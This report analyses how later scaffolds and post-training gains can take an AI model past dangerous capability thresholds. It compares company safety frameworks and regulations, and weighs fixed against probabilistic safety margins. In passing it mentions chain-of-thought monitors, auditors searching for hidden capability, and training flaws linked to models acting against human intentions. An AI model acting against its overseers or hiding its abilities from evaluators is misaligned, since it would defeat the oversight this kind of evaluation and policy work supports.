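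### When AI systems improve the scaffolds

Past rates come from a period when people invented nearly all the enhancements. Prompts and scaffolds suit automated improvement well, because an AI agent can change and test one within minutes, without training a new model. In an early demonstration, an agent built on GPT-4o rewrote the prompts of a small model that sorted research abstracts. The small model reached 40% and 44% accuracy with the agent's two prompts, compared with 0% and 24% with two simple prompts written by people. However, the agent needed detailed instructions, and the human prompts were a weak baseline. Wei and colleagues later listed automatic scaffold redesign among the ways a cyberattacker could improve an agent on a small budget.

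Research overall is also speeding up. METR assessed how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic in October 2026, and AP (2026) reported the finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Lorica writes that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

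Because gains multiply, a faster pace has a large effect. If people would have increased a model's effective compute 5-fold over some period, doubling the pace fits two such periods into one, for a 5 × 5 = 25-fold gain. That is probably an upper estimate for a fixed model, since the easiest improvements come first and the base model limits what any scaffold can do. It also assumes that outsiders speed up as much as Anthropic has. Still, if people will use a model for two years, its more capable successors will write scaffolds for it, so its developer should not assume that later gains will come at the past pace.

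### From a forecast to a probability

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer forecasts a model's effective compute at release, including planned post-training. The capability threshold is 10 times that amount. The developer expects later gains by someone who obtains the weights to multiply effective compute by a median of 5 over two years. It models the total uncertainty from every step of the forecast as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log₁₀ units.

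1. Convert the distance to the threshold: log₁₀ 10 = 1.
2. Convert the median later gain: log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70.
3. Subtract to find the distance that remains: 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
4. Divide by the uncertainty: 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.60 standard deviations.
5. Look up the chance that a normal variable lies more than 0.60 standard deviations above its mean: about 27%.

The central forecast is half the effective compute required to reach the threshold, but the model has more than a one in four chance of crossing it. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

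| Assumption changed | Remaining distance, log₁₀ | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 27% |
| No later gains | 1.00 | 2% |
| Customers without the weights, six months, median gain of 2 | 0.70 | 8% |
| Total uncertainty of 1.0 instead of 0.5 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Later gains at twice the pace, median of 25 | −0.40 | 79% |

The 0.5 could combine three errors, such as 0.30 for the base model, 0.20 for planned post-training and 0.35 for later gains. If these errors are independent, the developer adds their squares and takes the square root: √(0.30² + 0.20² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.50. But a breakthrough in reinforcement learning would probably increase the gains from planned post-training as well as the later gains. In the extreme case where all three errors always move together, they add up to 0.85, and the chance of crossing rises to 36%.

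A standard deviation of 0.5 looks optimistic for an outsider. If we treat Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 for a year of algorithmic progress as a 95% interval, that factor alone has a standard deviation of about 0.43. A developer knows its own algorithms much better than that, but has no such advantage in predicting what other people will invent. The normal distribution may also understate the chance of large surprises, because a new method like reasoning training can shift several links of the chain at once.

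## What do safety frameworks and laws require?

None of the main company frameworks requires the company to calculate the chance that later gains will take a model past a threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly promise to test existing models and retest them when enough has changed. Anthropic also had a numerical buffer but dropped it after about a year. European and Californian law now refers to such frameworks, so their exact wording matters to regulators as well as company staff.

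### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The first version included a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes testing any frontier model that had reached four times the compute of the last one tested. The company also re-tested its most capable model every three months to account for fine-tuning.

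Together, these numbers left little room for later gains. A model just outside the buffer at one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for everything else, including test errors and newly discovered techniques. Lifland and colleagues roughly estimate that later gains increase effective compute tenfold a year, which is probably too high. At that rate, later gains would use up the factor of 1.5 in about two months.

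The 2023 policy also had low pass marks for autonomous abilities. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model that completed half the tasks 10% of the time and never completed the others would therefore have met the threshold with an average success rate of 5%. A compute buffer also allows for later gains, but low pass marks do so by counting occasional success, which a better scaffold may make reliable.

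Anthropic's evaluators were supposed to use 1% of compute for elicitation. That was enough for most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, but it would be much too little to imitate the reinforcement learning developers do now.

Anthropic removed both the buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer size. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions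 might become necessary later.

That reassurance applies better to pretraining than to gains like those of reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

### From re-testing triggers to regular reports

Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The revised system, described in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required a comprehensive assessment if a model's effective compute had grown at least fourfold on tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last assessment.

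Anthropic tracked enhancements by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure their combined effect. Under this approach, six months counts the same whether or not someone invents a powerful new training method in that time. A fixed interval also protects less as research speeds up. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026, six months of work produces about as much progress as a year's work did before.

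In the assessment itself, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Widely accessible meant that a moderately resourced group could use the technique without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The showing had three parts that bear on later gains:

- **Elicitation.** Evaluators tested versions without safety training and considered the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.
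- **Headroom.** Anthropic left room for someone to steal the model in the months after testing, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning service, and so reach a threshold.
- **Forecasts.** Staff informally estimated how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this showing, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The 2025 policy dealt separately with missed capability and later gains. But it did not specify how much headroom to leave, and Anthropic acknowledged that estimating these future effects was very difficult. The policy also left out "surprising" inventions, which are the hardest to prepare for, and methods that were not "widely accessible", such as those that only a state might have.

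Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, has no fourfold trigger, no six-month limit on accumulated enhancements, no requirement to forecast better elicitation and no specific standard for how hard evaluators must try to elicit a model's capabilities. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

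A new scaffold built by customers would not by itself trigger one of these extra analyses, since both triggers concern a model that is more capable or riskier than those already analysed. Anthropic should still consider the scaffold in its next Risk Report. Regular reports on every deployed model are better than a rule that mainly covers new ones, but they will include later gains only if someone repeats the tests with better methods.

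Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, and in some cases the company could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

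Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying development if needed when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and says it may also pause in other circumstances. The consequences of a later gain that takes a model past a threshold are therefore less predictable than they were in 2025.

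### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The closest thing to a margin in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the alert threshold, which should warn the company if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The threshold has to be far enough below the critical level to cover all the progress Google expects between assessments. For example, if the critical level corresponded to 50% on some test and scores rose by about 10 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 40% or lower. If progress became twice as fast, it would have to be 30% or lower.

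Google calls this distance a "safety buffer" but does not give a number for it. If progress makes the buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the test results to tell whether the update corrected a badly placed threshold or was made for the company's convenience.

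Google seeks to test its models with suitable scaffolds and run-time compute, so that it assesses both the models alone and the systems people are likely to build with them. It also checks for material changes in capability after post-training runs. A new version of a released model needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or much better performance, and if the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. These checks cover Google's own further training. For gains that others achieve, Google's framework relies mainly on monitoring after release, which may not reveal what someone does with stolen weights.

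Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort than its own testers into eliciting most kinds of dangerous capability, so those tests need to be conservative. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into automating AI research, so it may use its own progress as evidence. This assumption is plausible for today's methods, but it doesn't allow for better ones that Google's own researchers might find next year.

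### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges the problem most clearly. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from a model, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI aims to approximate all the capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Its evaluators use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as they did with gpt-oss. This is a demanding standard for finding capability the model already has, but for later gains OpenAI promises only to include the uncertainty in its assessments, watch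 for new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed".

OpenAI's framework requires an assessment for new frontier models, for significant changes in how an existing model is offered, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, and for smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That is sensible for minor adjustments, but after the step from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, a developer can't rely on an assessment of an earlier model just because the base is similar.

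OpenAI published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, such as by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule this out. It did something similar in August 2026, when it paused some work on Astra.

This kind of margin is a rule for handling doubt and does not require a model to stay a certain distance below the threshold. It helps when evaluators are unsure what a model can do today. A model that is clearly below the threshold today but might cross it with next year's scaffold would need an additional forecast.

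### What the companies have in common

| Framework | Numerical buffer | When to assess again | Elicitation standard | Treatment of later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold effective compute | Fourfold compute or three months | 1% of compute | Buffer and low pass marks |
| Anthropic, 2025 | None | Fourfold effective compute or six months of enhancements | Match realistic attackers | Headroom of unstated size and informal forecasts |
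| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No specific standard | General plans for monitoring |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No number given | After material changes in capability | Suitable scaffolds and run-time compute | Alert thresholds and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No number given | After significant changes to the model or its release | Best available scaffolds, plus fine-tuning for open weights | Test results count as a lower bound |

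All of these frameworks centre on testing finished or partly trained models, and none requires a full safety case before pretraining begins. OpenAI comes closest, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach its Critical level. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic monitored models during pretraining and would have paused training if a model became as capable as one that required security measures Anthropic did not yet have in place. Neither rule requires a forecast of what users will add later.

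*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company describes how it factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments. It also argues that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed.

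Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The median was 21% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continuous monitoring, and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. These totals combine many criteria, so a company's overall score is a poor guide to how well it handles capability gains after training.

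Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which makes any margin hard to judge. In the invented example of a model with a 27% chance of crossing a threshold, a regulator would need to know what chance the company considers acceptable. The study also found that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave important decisions to the company, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

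The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could test thoroughly and still score badly because it had not written its methods down. The study predates the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google frameworks, so its scores do not reflect Anthropic's removal of its re-testing triggers.

### Rules already in force

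The European Union's AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can demonstrate compliance by voluntarily signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations.

The Code addresses later gains more directly than the current company frameworks do. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible changes in capability after the assessment and for the chance that evaluators failed to bring out everything the model could do. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

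The Code requires evaluators to elicit capabilities with state-of-the-art methods and to match what relevant misusers could realistically do. Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. This forecast is about the developer's future models and could include planned post-training, but it does not cover what outsiders will eventually get from a model already on the market.

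OpenAI's governance framework applies the Code's rules on updating assessments. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risk. One example it gives is further post-training that changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, which could include a much better scaffold.

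For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether an update is needed. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exception makes sense for a model that OpenAI is about to replace on its own servers, but it would make less sense for one with published weights, because people can keep improving the old version after its successor appears.

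California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could discourage precise commitments. If a company promised a sixfold buffer and left only a fourfold one, it would plainly have broken its promise, but it would be much harder to fault if it had promised only an "appropriate" buffer.

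### Proposals for prior approval

The United States has no federal law requiring approval of frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members of Congress had made three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Approval at release can account for planned post-training and any capabilities the evaluators elicit. To cover later gains, it would also need either an allowance for them at approval or a duty to reassess the model afterwards.

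Amodei's November 2026 plan, also only a proposal, includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find capabilities they had missed, but they would learn much less about later inventions. Even at the high rate of tenfold a year, later gains would multiply effective compute by only about 1.5 in 60 days and 1.8 in 90 days, whereas people may use a released model for years. The wait applies to the developer's use of the model for its own research, not to what customers or thieves might do with it.

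An international licensing body has only been proposed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and *Certified Safe* both place the main decision before or during training, when a regulator can still stop the run but knows least about how people will use the model. The compute buffer suggested in *Training Compute Thresholds* could help make up for this lack of knowledge, but it too is only a proposal.

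Outside evaluators who remain at a company after approval could reduce the need to predict everything. After key AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discussed how to make such arrangements useful. Evaluators with continuing access could repeat the important tests whenever a better scaffold appeared, a larger token budget became affordable or the developer trained the model further. They could also compare the results with the original forecast, so regulators would learn how large later gains usually are.

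For continuing assessment to work as a condition of approval, evaluators would need the right to repeat tests without waiting for the company to propose it, and a regulator would need the power to reopen its decision. Even then, the assessment protects the public only while someone can still restrict the model.

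## Should a case made before training carry a fixed margin?

A body that approves or refuses training runs could apply the same margin to every application. For example, it could refuse any run whose forecast effective compute at release is within a factor of 30 of a capability threshold, whatever the task, the developer or the likely users. It could instead calculate a margin for each case, or require no margin and rely on tests of the finished model.

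A run that falls inside the margin doesn't have to be refused. Davidson and colleagues proposed their safety buffer as a point at which protective measures should start. A body that followed this proposal could approve the run on the condition that the developer secures the weights and never publishes them.

### Why one number is attractive

Requiring no margin is the same as choosing a margin of 1, which is almost certainly too low. Test results are lower bounds on what a model can do, so a forecast based on earlier models' scores carries over whatever their evaluators missed. A release-day forecast also leaves out techniques that people invent later.

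Davidson and colleagues gave reasons to expect more such techniques. Models could learn to use more tools, and researchers could find better prompts, agent designs and ways to generate training data, although some techniques, such as majority voting, might be one-time gains with little left to improve. Techniques can also carry over from harmless tasks to dangerous ones. For example, developers had trained a second model to rate solutions to maths problems, and someone could train one to rate instructions for biological experiments.

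The survey doesn't give a size for the buffer, but it concludes that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times more pretraining, which would suggest a margin in that range. The range is only a rough guide, because many of the figures behind it come from benchmarks that suited the enhancement being tested.

METR's 2024 example protocol for evaluating models also adds a safety margin for later enhancements. The margin is meant to cover both the developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and work by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they stole the weights. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment to estimate roughly how large these gains might be. For a forecast that already includes planned post-training, the relevant figure is the 8-point gain from METR's own work on the agent. With a threshold of 50% success on a test, an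 8-point margin would mean refusing a model forecast to score above 42%. The true gain could have been as large as about 16 points, so a cautious body might set the line at 34%.

A fixed number also suits a body that knows less than the applicant. The developer has the trial runs, test records and specialists, so it will usually be better placed to argue for a smaller margin if every assumption is open to discussion. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a proposed limit on pretraining loss, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly consider a concrete metric harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

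But a developer can still get a run approved without changing the margin, by lowering its forecast or persuading the body to accept a higher threshold. A body that fixes the margin therefore also has to fix the test and the forecasting method, and decide who applies that method.

### How engineers use safety factors

Aircraft designers have worked with a fixed margin for decades. Part 25 of the US airworthiness regulations, which covers large passenger aircraft, generally requires a safety factor of 1.5. Designers work out the limit load, which is the greatest load they expect in service, and the structure must carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

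A factor this small is enough only because designers know a lot about the loads and the materials. The regulations specify gusts and manoeuvres that the designer must consider, and they require enough tests of each material to establish its strength statistically. Manufacturers can also test a whole structure to destruction. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the limit load.

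Part 25 also requires larger factors for parts whose strength is uncertain, likely to deteriorate in service, or variable because of how they are made. If realistic load tests haven't proved a fitting's strength, for example, the designer must multiply by a further 1.15, for a total of about 1.7.

For a planned AI model, the load corresponds to the capability that somebody eventually gets out of it, and the strength to the threshold. The load is not well known because there is no table of future scaffolds like the table of gusts, and because it keeps growing for as long as people use the model. An attacker can also try many scaffolds and keep the one that works, whereas gusts aren't aimed at the weakest point of a wing. The threshold is uncertain too, because a test's pass mark may not match the point where people can cause severe harm.

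Repeated testing is only partly possible. A developer can train many small models and test its last large one, but each frontier run is new, and nobody can let a catastrophe happen to find the point of failure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that there may be few generations of models before they become dangerous, which would leave forecasters little time to build a track record.

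The engineering comparison therefore supports a margin, and a larger one for a model that nobody has tested, but it doesn't support copying a number like 1.5. Cryptography is a closer parallel, because attacks on a cipher improve after it is in use. Designers allow for this by using longer keys than today's attacks require. They usually give up little by doing so, whereas a developer that leaves a margin on a training run gives up some of the capability it wants to sell.

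### Where a fixed number fails

The same margin can leave very different risks. In the invented example of a model's later gains, the forecaster's median estimate was that someone with the weights would multiply the model's effective compute by 5 over two years, with a total uncertainty of 0.5 in log₁₀ units. For three fixed margins, the table gives the chance that the model crosses the threshold if its forecast lies exactly at the edge of the margin.

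| People and period | Median later gain | Margin of 6 | Margin of 33 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers without the weights, six months | 2 | 17% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Someone with the weights, two years | 5 | 44% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The same, with progress at twice the pace | 25 | 89% | 40% | 11% |

A margin of 6, the size of the buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy, leaves a nearly even chance of a crossing in the second row. A margin of 33 lowers that risk to 5%, but it is stricter than necessary for customers and far too lax if progress speeds up.

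Gains also vary by task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress around the arrival of reasoning models. Three showed acceleration, but the one based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, did not. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on conditions like WeirdML's, in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. A margin fitted to the other three measures could be too large for such tasks, and one fitted to WeirdML would be too small for an attacker with tools and many attempts.

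A defender of fixed margins could reply that the body should choose a number large enough for the worst plausible case and accept some unnecessary caution in other cases. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, a margin of 33 keeps a developer about 13 months of progress short of the threshold. For the customers in the first row, a margin of 13 would keep the risk at 5%, so the fixed margin would hold the developer back an extra three or four months. A body might reasonably accept that delay for a biological weapon, but not for a less serious threat.

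A harder problem is that nobody knows how large later gains could be. Davidson and colleagues call it an open question how much enhancements can improve a model in combination, and their summary table includes a gain of more than 3,900-fold. Suppose a regulator had set a threshold at GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Counting only raw compute, a 3,900-fold margin would have ruled out any model that took more than about 5 × 10²¹ operations to train, including the six-billion-parameter model behind Toolformer. A 33-fold margin would have allowed GPT-3.

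It is unreasonable to set a margin by the highest estimate, especially one as doubtful as that. Aircraft rules don't require a wing to survive every conceivable load either. But if the margin won't cover every case, the body has to decide how much risk to accept, and a multiple alone doesn't show how much it accepted.

A small margin can then be worse than it looks, because developers, customers and politicians may take approval as proof of safety. The body could reduce this problem by publishing the assumed actor, period and chance of crossing, and an expiry date. It would still have to watch for developers planning every run to finish with just over the minimum margin, where forecast errors matter most.

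Any margin depends on measuring how far a model is from the threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, says that companies justify releasing models partly by upper bounds on the risk. If a model passes all the available tests, nobody can show whether it is 3 times or 30 times below a threshold. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems. This could keep general capability measurable for longer, but failure on unsolved mathematics wouldn't show that a model can't help with a cyberattack.

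### Margins that depend on the case

The body could set separate margins for each domain and type of actor. Pimpale and colleagues took a step toward this by making low- and high-elicitation forecasts for each of three benchmarks. The gap between the two forecasts was 33 points for software bugs and 11 for cybersecurity challenges, so one margin could not have fitted both. Because a small gap may only reflect a lack of effort at elicitation, the body should start with a larger margin in domains with few elicitation studies, as aircraft designers do with an unproven fitting.

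Margins that vary by actor have a different weakness, which is that a developer will prefer to be judged by the margin for customers, who don't have the weights, even though that is appropriate only if its security is good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights within two years, and a 27% chance that the thief then takes the model past the threshold. Theft alone adds a risk of 2.7%, more than half of a 5% limit, before the body counts any misuse by customers.

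A margin that follows from a tolerated probability makes the remaining risk explicit. The required multiple is

*M* = *G* × 10^(*z* × *s*),

where *G* is the median later gain, *s* is the total uncertainty in log₁₀ units and *z* depends on the accepted risk. For a 5% risk, *z* is about 1.64, so a median gain of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give 5 × 10^0.82, or about 33.

| Accepted chance of crossing | Margin if uncertainty is 0.3 | Margin if uncertainty is 0.5 | Margin if uncertainty is 1.0 |
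|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 22 | 96 |
| 5% | 16 | 33 | 221 |
| 1% | 25 | 73 | 1,060 |

The uncertainty matters more than the accepted risk. A developer that persuades the body to use an uncertainty of 0.3 instead of 0.5 halves its margin at a 5% risk, without making the model safer. The body should therefore set a minimum uncertainty based on the errors in past forecasts, including errors that developers would prefer to leave out. The body itself also has to choose the accepted risk, because that choice depends on how severe the harm would be and who would suffer it.

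A developer can replace part of this guesswork by using worst-case elicitation on its previous model. A team would try to make that model as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then measure how much more it could do than in ordinary tests. This would measure the gap on dangerous tasks instead of estimating it from maths problems. But a larger model may gain more or less from the same methods, and the developer would still have to forecast the gains from later techniques.

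If the body can reopen its decision, it can approve a run with a smaller margin and require new tests after set events, such as the end of a fixed period, a large increase in the computation users can afford, or a scaffold that greatly raises scores on ordinary tasks. The run still needs some margin, because the model must stay below the threshold until the next test. For example, if a new test is required only after effective compute grows fourfold, a margin of less than fourfold could let the model cross the threshold before anyone checks.

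Monitoring could justify a smaller margin. In the example, if tests of the finished model reduced the errors for the base model and planned post-training to a combined 0.1, the total uncertainty would fall from 0.5 to 0.36 and the margin for a 5% risk from 33 to about 20. After release, the body could compare the gains users achieved with the forecast and lower its estimate of later gains if users consistently fell short. It should do this slowly, because a year of small gains may mean only that few people tried, and one new training method can produce larger gains than several years of data suggested.

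| Rule | What the body needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed multiple | A forecast and a threshold on the same scale | Quick to check and hard to bargain down | The remaining risk differs from case to case |
| Margins by domain and actor | Data on gains for each threat | Matches the likely misuse | Little data on dangerous tasks |
| Tolerated probability | An accepted risk and an estimate of uncertainty | Makes the remaining risk explicit | Overconfidence shrinks the margin |
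| Worst-case elicitation | The previous model's weights and a skilled team | Measures gains on dangerous tasks | Covers only today's methods |
| Re-testing triggers | Lasting access and the power to restrict the model | Can correct a bad forecast | Can't recall published or stolen weights |
| A margin that shrinks | Reliable records of what users achieve | Rewards good forecasts | Slow to reveal a sudden jump |

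### Making developers defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would put less weight on the size of the margin than on the reasons for it. They propose that developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, unless publication would help an attacker. Independent experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the assumptions were not adequately justified.

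For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones and that the evaluators have brought out enough of the model's capability. A forecast needs more:

- Evaluators have considered the new threats that the next model could pose.
- Certain warning signs, which the paper calls precursor capabilities, always appear before the dangerous capability.
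- The tests measure those precursors well, and evaluators bring them out fully.
- The gap in training compute between precursor and danger is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time.
- Evaluators track everything that could make the model more capable, including data and algorithms as well as compute.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

The assumed compute gap acts as a margin. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't robustly justify it, because no method predicts how large the gap will be or even whether there will be one. The precursor and the dangerous capability could appear together if both depended on the same underlying skill. Barnett and Thiergart are also sceptical about forecasts, and quote a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that predicting a model's capabilities before training is "like a fun guessing game". Developers now have better forecasting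 methods than that remark suggests, but nobody has shown that these methods can reliably predict dangerous skills in a new kind of model.

They are more optimistic about misuse, where evaluators only have to match what malicious people could get from the model. For harm a model might cause by itself, they see no current way to show that elicitation was adequate, because evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities.

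This lets an approval body spot weak assumptions behind a reassuring number. If a developer applied with a 33-fold margin, reviewers could ask why it expected a fivefold median gain, which actors it had in mind and what would happen if the weights leaked. They could also check that its list of causes of capability gains included new reinforcement learning methods.

Taken strictly, though, the proposal has the same problem as a very large margin, because a body that followed it would refuse most frontier runs. In high-risk cases, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, and they believe that many can't currently be justified. Refusing most runs may be the right decision if the possible harm is severe enough, but it should be made openly and not as a side effect of requiring developers to justify their assumptions. A less strict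 body could require an extra margin for each assumption that was plausible but unproven. It would then have to judge how much to add, and developers could again bargain over the amount.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

The most prominent recent proposal for a fixed line came from OpenAI in November 2026. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage. One example of a milestone that Pachocki mentions is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

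Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732. At the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in roughly two and a half to four months. At its pace between 2022 and 2025, it would have taken about one and a half to two and a half years. A fixed distance in loss can therefore take very different amounts of time to cover.

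A body could compare a planned model with a limit on loss before training starts, because developers can forecast loss from small runs. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as calling perplexity a natural metric for limits in many schemes for pacing AI development. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks it is much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute is a large part of the acceleration in AI research. A limit on loss would include that gain in efficiency, which a limit on compute would miss.

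Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports with figures. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. For instance, a minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the limit by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z, because it gave that letter zero probability, would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or find it unclear whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the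 training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

Even honest developers would need a common scale. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The loss per token is 0.90 for the model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.69 for the one that splits it into 1,300, so only the second would break a rule against going below 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this if both developers tested on the same text. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that they hadn't made a specific proposal.

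Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training environments contributed to recent incidents. Better post-training methods would also increase the later gains that a margin is supposed to cover.

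Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from the original post: comparing companies, the weak connection between loss and results on useful tests, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. They add that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour a limit on loss, preferably with an independent referee, because even an incomplete limit can slow progress and companies can improve it later.

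They also warn about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Companies would keep finding better algorithms, and thieves could steal them, or a company could break the limit and apply them all at once. Better post-training methods need no new pretraining run, so people could apply them immediately to existing models. An approval body would therefore have to raise its allowance for later gains during a long pause, even though no larger base model had appeared.

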